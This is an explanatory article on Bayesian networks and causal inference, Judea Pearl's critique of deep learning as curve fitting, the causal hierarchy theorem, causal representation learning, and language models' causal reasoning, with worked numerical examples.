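# Bayesian network and causal inference researchers on deep learning and AI risk

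## Bayesian networks, causal models and the researchers who built them

Bayesian networks and structural causal models are mathematical tools for reasoning under uncertainty. A Bayesian network represents a reasoner's beliefs about many variables, so that the reasoner can revise them all when evidence comes in. A structural causal model represents how each variable gets its value, so that one can work out what would happen if somebody changed it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s and the modern form of structural causal models from the 1990s, and won the 2011 Turing Award.

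Researchers in Bayesian networks and causal inference were already established in AI when deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, overtook their methods in the 2010s. Several of them became prominent critics of deep learning, and some now work on how people can keep control of AI systems. Their arguments on both subjects depend on a few definitions.

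### Expert systems and their trouble with uncertainty

Much of the AI of the early 1980s consisted of expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Because most medical knowledge is too uncertain to express as rules that are simply true or false, the designers of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each rule and devised a procedure for combining the factors.

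In 1991 Henrion, Breese and Horvitz described the flaws of rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*. MYCIN had no record of how common each disease was, so in effect it treated all infections as equally likely before seeing the evidence. Prevalence matters in diagnosis. Mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease relatively rare, but the two can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, so a physician who ignores prevalence will misdiagnose. The rules also ran only from symptom to disease, with no easy way to predict symptoms from a disease. They handled competing explanations badly too. If someone is sneezing, the cause could be a cold or an allergy, and finding a cat in the room makes the allergy more likely and the cold less likely. This effect, called "explaining away", follows automatically from probability theory, but a rule-writer has to add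 it by hand for each case.

Probability was hard to use because the textbook method starts from a joint distribution, a table that gives a probability for every combination of values. For n yes-or-no propositions the table has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a billion for thirty propositions. Early diagnostic programs avoided such a large table by assuming that a patient has only one disease and that, given the disease, the symptoms are independent. Despite these crude assumptions, the method worked surprisingly well. Henrion and colleagues cite a program for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, against 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians. But critics called the scheme "Idiot's Bayes", and enthusiasm for it faded in the early 1970s.

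### What a Bayesian network is

Pearl started by observing that people handle uncertainty fairly well without any such table. In *Turing Award Winner*, an interview on The Peterman Pod, he attributed this to a sense of relevance. Nobody making a diagnosis wastes effort on the colour of an uncle's eyes, because it is irrelevant. Conditional independence formalises this idea. Variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A. Pearl (1986) argued in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that people judge conditional independence more confidently than they give numerical probabilities, and proposed recording those judgments first, as a graph.

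A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables, each with a probability table conditional on its parents (the nodes that send arrows into it). The joint distribution is the product of those tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The formula comes from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution and any ordering of the variables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) … P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

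The network shortens each factor by dropping the earlier variables that make no difference to someone who knows the parents. Pearl's own example has six variables:

P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁) P(x₄ | x₁, x₂) P(x₅ | x₂, x₃) P(x₆ | x₅)

If every variable is yes-or-no, this takes 15 numbers (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 2), where the full table takes 63. With thirty variables and at most three parents each, 240 numbers are enough. An expert can also fill in each small table without looking at the others, and the product is always a consistent distribution, which mattered a good deal to people building expert systems. Someone who instead writes down probabilities for arbitrary pairs of variables will usually contradict themselves.

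The arrows also show when one variable gives information about another. In a chain A → B → C, or a fork A ← B → C, anyone who knows B learns nothing more about C from A. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent until somebody learns B. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Judea Pearl* episode, Pearl gives the example of a bell that rings whenever at least one of two coins lands tails. The coins are independent, but among the tosses where the bell rang, heads on one coin means tails on the other. The example of the cat and the cold has the same structure.

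To compute with the network, Pearl treated each node as a small processor that exchanges messages with its neighbours. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, reported that if there is only one path between any two nodes, new evidence spreads through the graph in a single pass. This method can fail when the graph has loops, because messages can circulate around them forever. He offered several workarounds, such as merging nodes or reasoning through the cases separately, but each takes more computation as the loops become more entangled. Gregory Cooper later proved that exact inference in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all of them. The networks therefore made probabilistic computation practical only where variables have few direct dependencies.

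### The Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference

Mainstream AI researchers in 1985 thought that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data. According to Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, the advocates of probability felt that they were not getting a fair hearing and organised their own meeting. The first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) took place in Los Angeles on 10–12 July 1985, and Kanal and Lemmer edited its proceedings. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that others in AI had seen those who shared Pearl's outlook as outsiders.

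The people at the conference also disagreed with one another. That same year, Cheeseman (1985) declared in *In Defense of Probability* that the many rival schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary, since "probability is all that is needed". Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree, took the opposite side at the conference. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) asked how a probabilist would represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", where both "likely" and "young" are vague, and infer from it how likely it is that Mary is not very young.

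Parsons, who was not a probabilist, thought that the two camps had agreed to respect each other by the end of the decade, but he also overheard enough conversations to know that the probabilists believed they had won. They had a good case on expert systems. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, David Heckerman and MYCIN's creator, Edward Shortliffe, found that belief networks (another name for Bayesian networks) overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. The conference has met every year since 1985, and AUAI, the association that runs it, counts the 2025 meeting in Rio de Janeiro as the 41st.

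### From belief to cause

Pearl at first believed that probability captured the whole of human reasoning. He told The Peterman Pod that he changed his mind after noticing that experts always drew the arrows in their networks from cause to effect, although the definition of a Bayesian network doesn't require it. Any ordering of the variables gives a valid network, but a poor ordering can require many more arrows. His 1986 paper gives the example of a detector that goes off if any of n coins lands heads. The graph needs only n arrows if the coins come first in the ordering, but it needs an arrow between every pair of nodes if the detector comes first.

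Causal arrows also need less revision when something changes. If a carmaker moves one component in a new model, an engineer whose diagnostic system follows the causal direction can revise one part of the system and keep the rest. Neither probability theory nor ordinary algebra has notation for causal direction. Pearl gives the example of a barometer. The equation linking its needle to atmospheric pressure can be solved for either, so a robot with only the equation might try to improve the weather by pushing the needle.

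Scientists had drawn causal arrows before. Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, trace the practice to the geneticist Sewall Wright. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later became a leading figure in AI safety.) What Pearl added was a general semantics. A structural causal model, as Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it, has background variables U that stand for unobserved noise, observed variables V, a probability distribution over U, and for each observed variable a function that produces its value from its direct causes and the noise:

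vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, u)

Here paᵢ stands for the direct causes. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and never the reverse.

An intervention, do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the model, one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model. It can differ from P(y | x), the probability of y among cases in which X took the value x without intervention.

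A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. Pearl (2014) worked one through in a keynote lecture. A student called Joe receives an educational treatment X, studies for a time Z and gets a score Y, according to the equations

X = ε₁, Z = 0.5X + ε₂, Y = 0.7X + 0.4Z + ε₃

Joe's record is X = 0.5, study time Z = 1.0 and score Y = 1.9. To calculate what he would have scored with twice the study time, we first use his record to find his personal noise term, ε₃ = 1.9 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 1.15. We then replace the equation for Z with Z = 2.0 and recompute his score as 0.35 + 0.8 + 1.15 = 2.30. The first step distinguishes a counterfactual from an intervention, because a question about students in general would average over ε₃ instead of using Joe's value.

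### A worked example: the gene, the smoker and the disease

Suppose that half of a population carries a gene G. Carriers smoke (X = 1) with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. A disease Y depends only on the gene: carriers get it with probability 0.6, others with probability 0.1. Smoking does nothing at all. The statistician R. A. Fisher seriously proposed a story of this kind about lung cancer in the 1950s. He was wrong about lung cancer, but the arithmetic is worth seeing. In a population of 1,000 people, the expected numbers are:

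| Group | People | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, smokes | 400 | 240 |
| Gene, does not smoke | 100 | 60 |
| No gene, smokes | 100 | 10 |
| No gene, does not smoke | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 smokers, 250 are ill, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.5. Of the 500 non-smokers, 100 are ill, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. Smoking appears to more than double the risk. The gene is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

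If everybody were made to smoke, nobody's genes would change, so 500 carriers would fall ill at a rate of 0.6 and 500 non-carriers at a rate of 0.1, which makes 350 cases. There would also be 350 cases if everybody were forbidden to smoke, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.35.

The general formula follows from the factorisation. Before any intervention,

P(g, x, y) = P(g) P(x | g) P(y | x, g)

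The intervention deletes the mechanism by which the gene influences smoking, so the factor P(x | g) drops out and the other two stay:

P(g, y | do(x)) = P(g) P(y | x, g)

Summing over the values of the gene gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_g P(y | x, g) P(g)

Ordinary conditioning gives P(y | x) = Σ_g P(y | x, g) P(g | x), which differs from the expression for intervention only in using the weights P(g | x) instead of P(g). Eighty percent of smokers carry the gene, compared with 50 percent of the population, so conditioning gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 and intervention gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

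No one could have known from the table alone to use this formula. Suppose G instead stands for tar in the lungs, and that smoking causes the tar and the tar causes the disease. Half the population smokes, and tar builds up in 80 percent of smokers and, because of dirty air, in 20 percent of nonsmokers. Every number in the table stays the same, but compulsory smoking would now raise the disease rate to 0.5 and a ban would lower it to 0.2. Both graphs, X ← G → Y and X → G → Y, are correct Bayesian networks for the data, but a ban would reduce disease only under the second. Choosing between them requires information from outside the table, such as an experiment or the knowledge that smoking does not alter one's genes.

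When nobody has measured the gene, researchers need to know whether the causal effect is identifiable, that is, whether the observed data and the assumptions in the graph fix its value. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed how to use a causal diagram to find out. His do-calculus has three rules, which specify when one may ignore an observation, treat an action as if it were an observation, or ignore an action. If repeated use of the rules removes every "do" from an expression, observational data are enough to estimate the effect. Two teams proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that if they cannot identify an effect, no other derivation from the same graph can.

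### Two communities and several schools

An insurer pricing a policy for a smoker from this population needs the figure 0.5, while a health ministry considering a ban needs 0.35. The two research communities differ in roughly this way. Probabilistic modellers want calibrated inference, in which, for example, 80 percent of the claims they make with 80 percent confidence are true. Causal researchers want to know the effects of actions, and a modeller can be perfectly calibrated about smokers without knowing what a ban would do. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define their field as "the science of understanding the consequences of interventions", and add that it needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

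The two communities overlap a good deal in practice. Pearl belongs to both, and Thomas Richardson, who co-wrote that definition, chairs the association that runs UAI. Researchers in both communities also use influence diagrams, which add decisions and utilities to a Bayesian network.

Causal researchers are also divided among themselves. Statisticians mostly learned the subject through potential outcomes, the framework associated with Donald Rubin and James Robins. In this framework, each person i has an outcome Yᵢ(1) with treatment and an outcome Yᵢ(0) without it, and nobody observes both. To estimate the average difference, the analyst assumes that among people with the same measured characteristics, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls this conditional exchangeability. In the gene example, it holds within each group, carriers and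 non-carriers, and leads to the same adjustment formula and the same result of 0.35.

In *The Mathematics of Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl (2007) complained that the potential outcomes framework lacks a formal basis and uses language so opaque that investigators struggle to tell whether their assumptions reflect what they know. The complaint about language has some merit, because it is easier to argue about whether an arrow belongs between smoking and a gene than about whether unobservable quantities are independent. But the two approaches differ less than his tone suggests, since a structural causal model also generates potential outcomes, such as Joe's 2.30.

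Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked instead how much of the graph they could recover from the data. Their work began the field of causal discovery. A typical algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, deletes the link wherever the pair is independent given some set of the others, and then looks for colliders, whose distinctive pattern of dependence reveals the direction of their arrows. Spirtes's abstract on PhilArchive describes one such method, whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables if the graph's connectivity is fixed. On the smoking data, the algorithm would correctly delete the link between smoking and disease. It would then stop, because the gene and tar explanations imply the same independencies.

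### Deep learning and the problem of control

A neural network is a long series of numerical operations with adjustable parameters, called weights. Researchers train it by showing it examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. They don't name the variables inside, draw arrows between them or specify which are independent of each other. A doctor therefore can't dispute a single weight among billions the way they could dispute an arrow from a gene to a disease, which is a specific claim about the world. The advantage is that no expert has to supply the structure, and performance keeps improving with more data and computing power.

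The change came one field at a time. The usual landmark is 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network. Speech recognition had long relied on hidden Markov models, which are simple chain-shaped Bayesian networks, but neural networks took over at about the same time. They took over language processing later in the decade. Epidemiologists and economists went on using causal methods because they study the effects of treatments and policies.

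When Lex Fridman suggested to Pearl that deep networks are "conditional probability estimators", Pearl was delighted with the description. A network trained only on the smoking and disease records above would learn 0.5 and 0.2, which are correct for the insurer's question but not for the ministry's.

The growing power of such networks has made two further terms common in both communities. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Both relate to the older work because a machine may be uncertain about what people want, and its actions have effects, possibly on the people who could switch it off. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), presented at the UAI conference, represents loss of control as a causal diagram with nodes for the human's command,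 the machine's decision and whether the machine shuts down.

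## Pearl's argument that deep learning is curve fitting

A network that has learned only conditional probabilities can help the insurer in the smoking example but not the ministry. In 2018 Pearl turned this point into a criticism of deep learning as a whole. In a May interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that all its impressive achievements "amount to just curve fitting". Curve fitting means adjusting a function's parameters until its outputs match a set of data points, as when drawing a line through a scatter plot. Pearl thought that deep networks do the same thing with far more complicated functions. Adnan Darwiche, another Bayesian network researcher at UCLA, had called this "function-fitting" the year before.

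Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, made the case at more length, and he made it again in *The Book of Why*, which he wrote for general readers with the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie. The argument has three premises:

1. Learning systems work by fitting functions to observed data.
2. Observed data, in any quantity, cannot settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
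3. Human-level intelligence needs answers to both kinds of question.

If Pearl's argument is correct, more data and bigger networks will not be enough for human-level intelligence, and machines will also need a causal model. He told Quanta Magazine that it was "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations are not enough. He also said he was very impressed with deep learning, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

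Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can’t Reason Why*, give the example of a drugstore that lets a learning program called Charlie set its prices. Charlie finds that past changes in the price of toothpaste were not correlated with sales, so it recommends a higher price. A month later, sales have dropped. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, but Charlie raised the price when they had not, so customers went elsewhere.

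### The ladder of causation

Pearl ranks questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs. The lowest is association, or what one observation indicates about another, P(y | x). The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)). The highest is the counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), which is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions on the lower rungs. For instance, one can predict the effect of doubling a price by asking what would have happened if the price had been twice as high. The reverse isn't true. Under Pearl's rule, answering a question on any rung requires information from that rung or a higher one.

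*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the same drug looks very different on each of the three rungs. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients all survive if they take the drug, and 70 percent survive without it. Among everyone else, nobody survives with the drug and 30 percent survive without it. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients show.

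| Rung | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everybody took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would the drug have saved? | 2% |

The drug looks good in the hospital's records because the doctors give it mostly to people it helps. Treating everybody would be a disaster. Of the three rows, only the counterfactual one shows that the doctors rarely withheld the drug from someone it would have saved.

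### Two pairs of models

A coin toss is enough to show the gap between association and intervention. Suppose that X is the result of a fair coin toss and Y copies X. Now suppose instead that X and Y both copy a hidden fair coin toss. Setting X to 1 would make Y equal 1 in the first case but would not affect Y in the second. In both cases, though, about half of the records have X = 0 and Y = 0 and the rest have X = 1 and Y = 1, so collecting more records would not show which case is true.

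The two models give different results when someone sets X to 1 by hand. If Y copies X, then Y also becomes 1, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1. If Y copies the hidden coin, setting X has no effect on Y, and the probability is 0.5. Any procedure whose only input is the records, whether a statistician or a neural network carries it out, must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

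Bareinboim and colleagues generalize this construction. For any model whose variables depend on one another, one can build a second model in which they all depend on a single hidden source instead, and both models will produce identical observational data.

A lack of correlation doesn't prove a lack of effect either. In another of their examples, each patient has two hidden coins and takes a treatment only if the coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads survive with or without treatment. Those whose first coin is tails survive only if their second coin is heads and they take the treatment, which they never do because their coins don't match. In the records, 50 percent of patients survive whether or not they were treated, but treating everybody would raise survival to 75 percent.

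An experiment would detect that effect. The gap between intervention and counterfactual is harder to accept, because it remains even after a perfect experiment. Suppose that a randomised trial assigns treatment X by coin flip, and that Y = 1 means the patient survives. Each patient also has a hidden fair coin V. Compare two equations for survival:

Y = V

Y = X XOR V

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Under the first equation, the treatment has no effect. Under the second, patients with V = 0 survive only if treated and patients with V = 1 survive only if untreated, so the treatment saves half the population and kills the other half. The trial would give the same result in both cases, with 50 percent survival in each group.

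If a patient had the treatment and died, then X = 1 and Y = 0. Under the first equation, V must be 0, and the patient would also have died without treatment. Under the second, 1 XOR V = 0, so V = 1, and without treatment the patient would have survived, because Y = 0 XOR 1 = 1. The treatment either made no difference or was fatal, and nobody can observe the same patient without treatment to find out which.

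### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that these examples are typical. They say that a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every other model that agrees with that model on all lower-rung questions also agrees with it on all higher-rung questions. If the second rung collapsed to the first, one could work out every effect of every action from correlations. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost every structural causal model, no rung collapses to a lower one.

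"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If we treat models that agree on all counterfactuals as the same, each distinct model can be represented as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero. Similarly, a point picked at random in a square has zero probability of landing exactly on the diagonal, even though the diagonal contains infinitely many points.

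The model in which Y copies the coin X is one of the exceptions. Once experiments have shown that Y always equals the value X is set to, every individual must respond the same way, so the experiments also determine every counterfactual. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but in which some action has a different effect.

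"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models, not that collapse is rare in the world. Engineers build light switches and logic gates to be deterministic, so the exceptional models may be common in practice. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version with a different mathematical notion of smallness, in which substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models. Their result depends less on how one measures volume, but it still doesn't measure how often the exceptional models occur in the world.

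The theorem also allows partial answers, since a collapse requires the data to settle every question on the higher rung. In the smoking example, 25 percent of the population smokes and is ill, and 50 percent does not smoke. If everybody had to smoke, the first group would still be ill, and anywhere from none to all of the second group might become ill. So the disease rate under compulsory smoking must be between 0.25 and 0.75, whatever role genes or tar play. The same reasoning puts the rate under a ban between 0.1 and 0.6. The data therefore rule out some disease rates without establishing whether smoking is harmful.

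### Learning from experiments

The theorem limits what any learner, neural network or not, can learn from a given kind of data. Suppose we train an ordinary neural network on records from a population in which a coin flip decided who smoked. Smokers and non-smokers would carry the gene equally often, and the network would learn a disease rate of 0.35 for both groups, which is what the ministry needs. This would still be curve fitting, but it would give the causal answer because P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)) when only the coin flip influences X.

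Bayesian networks have the same limit. The gene and tar graphs, for example, fit the same smoking data but predict different effects of a ban. In his 2018 paper, Pearl puts the Bayesian networks he invented on the bottom rung with deep learning, describing both as efficient ways to compute conditional probabilities.

The claim that learning systems get only observed data was already doubtful in 2018. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, choosing moves and observing the results. Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly list reinforcement learning under intervention. Pearl concedes in *Theoretical Impediments* that children learn the effects of interventions through play and that AI planners do so by carrying out the actions available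 to them. Pearl and Mackenzie go slightly further, conceding that machines could reach the higher rungs in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess.

Pearl's remark about all the achievements of deep learning was therefore too strong. He makes a narrower claim in *The Book of Why*. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) quotes the passage, which limits the claim to systems that "use only rung-one data and do not have a causal model". This narrower claim follows from the theorem.

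A system that acts, however, learns only about the actions it has tried, in the circumstances where it tried them, and some interventions, such as banning cigarettes, can't practically be repeated thousands of times as experiments. Pearl's complaint was about interventions that a system had not encountered before. Experiments alone don't settle counterfactuals either, as the example of the patient in the trial shows. But a system can learn from text about interventions it hasn't tried, because people write down the results of their experiments. The LessWrong post *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* reports that Pearl revised his view after the release of ChatGPT.

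### Neural networks as causal models

Assumptions can partly substitute for experiments. In *Theoretical Impediments*, Pearl proposes an "inference engine" that takes in a causal diagram, a question and some data. It first uses the diagram to derive a formula for the answer, such as the adjustment formula, or reports that no formula exists. It then estimates the formula from the data. Pearl says that deep learning excels at this second step. He wanted to give neural networks a causal model to work from, and his proposal doesn't require anyone to stop using them.

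Xia and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, went further and built the causal model out of neural networks. A neural causal model is a structural causal model in which a separate network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. They proved that for any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model agrees with it on all three rungs.

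They also proved that the hierarchy theorem still applies. A neural causal model can represent either the case where Y copies X or the hidden coin, but both versions fit the records perfectly, so there is no reason to expect training on the records to produce the right one. A network flexible enough to represent cause and effect will not necessarily learn it, however much data it is given, and people who infer that it will are confusing what a network can represent with what it can learn.

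The remedy is to build the causal diagram into the networks, so that each one takes input only from the variables that the diagram shows as direct causes. Xia and colleagues then train two copies to match the observed data, one while maximizing the effect in question and the other while minimizing it. If both copies give the same value, the diagram and the data together determine the effect, and that value is the answer. If the values differ, the algorithm reports failure.

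With the smoking data, the two copies would finish at 0.75 and 0.25, the limits calculated above, if nobody has measured the gene and the diagram allows both an effect of smoking and an unknown common cause. If researchers have measured the gene and drawn it as the only common cause, both copies would finish at 0.35.

With perfect training and unlimited data, this procedure identifies the same effects as the do-calculus. Xia and colleagues tested it in simulations on eight small diagrams, four with identifiable effects and four without, and the results supported the approach. The procedure is still far from a system that learns about the world from video. A person has to supply the diagram, and a wrong diagram that happens to fit the data will produce a wrong answer with no warning.

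### Does intelligence need all three rungs?

Pearl's case for his third premise is partly historical. Evolution took millions of years to give eagles their eyesight, through a process he compares to machine learning. He argues that people built eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand years because they could imagine a different environment and ask what would happen in it. More practically, he points out that courts ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. He told Quanta Magazine that a robot scientist would have to plan experiments, and that a team of football-playing robots would improve if one could tell another, "You should have passed me the ball".

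An intelligent being almost certainly has to handle such questions, but the hierarchy theorem applies to people too. A court can't rerun the accident and a footballer can't replay the pass, so people rely on assumptions about how things work. These assumptions come from their own experiments, from other people and perhaps from evolution, and they are often wrong. Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, liked to point out that young children asked what causes the wind often say it is the moving branches of trees.

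The premise is plausible if it means that an intelligent machine must get causal assumptions from somewhere and be able to reason with them. Pearl's conclusion depends on where those assumptions can come from. In 2018 he expected that people would program conceptual models into machines within perhaps ten years, and that machines would later propose and test their own. His argument gives no reason why a neural network could not do this if its training includes more than passive observations.

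### How deep learning researchers replied

A common reply was that deep learning differs from curve fitting because its practitioners work so hard to avoid overfitting, in which a model matches the quirks of its training data and does badly on new cases. Somebody raised this after Pearl gave a talk at a machine learning workshop. Pearl (2017) answered in *NIPS 2017* that a system that avoids overfitting is still optimising some property of the observed data, so it remains on the first rung. The coin example shows that he was right. A network that avoids overfitting entirely will predict new records perfectly, but it still cannot predict what happens if somebody sets X by hand.

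Other researchers accepted much of the criticism. Slashdot's *An AI Pioneer Wants His Algorithms To Understand the 'Why'* (2019) quotes Bengio as calling the integration of causality into AI "a big thing". He complained that current methods assume a system will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, which is often false in real life.

LeCun thought Pearl was right about classic neural networks but was overlooking the many people who had begun to work on causal inference with newer ones. He was less impressed with Pearl's remedy, graphical models, because experts had always had to write down the knowledge in them, which he considered impractical on a large scale.

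Léon Bottou, LeCun's colleague at Facebook, proposed a way to get causal knowledge without the expert. His idea, described in MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does*, is to train on data from several contexts and keep only the correlations that hold in all of them. In the smoking example, a second country might have the same gene but different smoking habits. The rate of disease among smokers would then differ between the countries, because a different share of smokers would carry the gene, but the rate among carriers would be 0.6 in both. A system that keeps only stable correlations would therefore predict disease from the gene rather than from smoking.

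This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem, because a difference between contexts is a sort of unplanned experiment. How well it works depends on which contexts are available. If smokers in both countries are equally likely to carry the gene, the misleading correlation will look stable too.

Pearl's tone became milder. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) distinguishes "data fitting" from "data interpreting", which uses data to help understand the processes that produced them, and asks for a better balance between the two.

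### Causal representation learning

Pearl's methods start from variables that somebody has already named, such as smoking and disease. A robot with a camera gets millions of pixels instead, and it makes little sense to ask what one pixel causes. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a research programme to address this problem. They define causal representation learning as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations.

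They trace the weaknesses of deep learning to its reliance on data that are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example, in training and in use, is a separate draw from the same distribution. Under that condition, statistical theory guarantees that suitable algorithms will approach the lowest achievable error, which helps explain why networks can match people when they have enough data. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when a change in the environment makes new data differ from the training data. For example, an image recogniser may fail to recognise a familiar object in front of an unusual background.

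An intervention is one source of distribution shift. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine a lender that predicts repayment from a person's current debt and address. Once people know this, some will pay off debt to improve their score, which probably makes them more likely to repay, while others will move to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. A lender that uses only the causes of repayment would be harder to fool.

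To learn the causal variables, one assumes that the observations X come from a few hidden variables S₁, …, Sₙ through an unknown function G:

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

The task is to recover the hidden variables from X alone. For independent and identically distributed data this is impossible without further assumptions, because infinitely many sets of hidden variables explain the observations equally well. Suppose that S₁ and S₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Then so do the mixtures

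T₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2, T₂ = (S₁ − S₂)/√2

A network that learns T₁ and T₂ can reconstruct every image perfectly, since one can calculate S₁ and S₂ from them. But if S₁ is the position of a cup and S₂ is the brightness of the lamp, T₁ and T₂ are each a meaningless blend of position and brightness.

Schölkopf and colleagues suggest looking at what happens when something changes. Their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that a change in the world usually affects only a few causal mechanisms. Moving the cup changes S₁ but not S₂, whereas it changes both T₁ and T₂. A learner that prefers variables in which changes are sparse will therefore reject the blend. In their example, a finger pushing a cube changes many pixels but only two positions.

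They acknowledged that researchers did not agree on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, that the usual division into training and test data might be inadequate for evaluating them, and that researchers often lacked algorithms that worked on a large scale even for the cases they understood.

Much of the theory since then concerns identifiability, which here means whether the data determine the hidden variables, up to harmless differences such as their order and units. Earlier proofs needed either counterfactual data, which are very hard to get, or restrictions on the form of the equations. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) showed that data from interventions can be enough without such restrictions, even if the learner is not told which variable each intervention affected. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with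 unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, one can reconstruct the graph connecting the hidden variables with at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, without knowing in advance how many hidden variables there are.

These theorems are consistent with Pearl's view of what passive data lack, but they use interventions in place of the expert's diagram. They assume ideal conditions, and the methods have performed poorly when those conditions don't hold. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a small optical experiment. They controlled its inputs, so they knew the true causal variables and could check whether an algorithm had recovered them from the measurements. None of the methods they chose to represent the field's main approaches recovered the variables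 consistently.

To find out why, Gamella and colleagues replaced the physical apparatus with a simpler simulation. Most of the methods failed on the simulation too, which suggests that even their published successes are hard to reproduce. Some of the others depended on assumptions about G, the function that turns causes into measurements, and those assumptions did not hold for the real apparatus.

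## Whether language models can reason about causes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Pearl's 2018 argument implied that such a network would stay on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation, because predicting words from other words is association. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave sensible answers to many questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and Pearl reexamined his argument to find out why.

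Pearl gave his explanation in Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, his co-author Mackenzie (2023) asked him for his first reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl replied that he had had to reconsider his proof. He had overlooked the possibility that "the text in the training database would itself contain causal information". A program could repeat what people had written about causes without access to the data behind it.

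Pearl tested ChatGPT with a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner be alive if the first rifleman had held his fire? The answer to this counterfactual question is no, because the second rifleman received the same signal and would have fired anyway. ChatGPT first said that it is dangerous to shoot people. After more prompting, it said that the second rifleman could still have killed the prisoner. It finally gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, explaining that the death had more than one sufficient cause.

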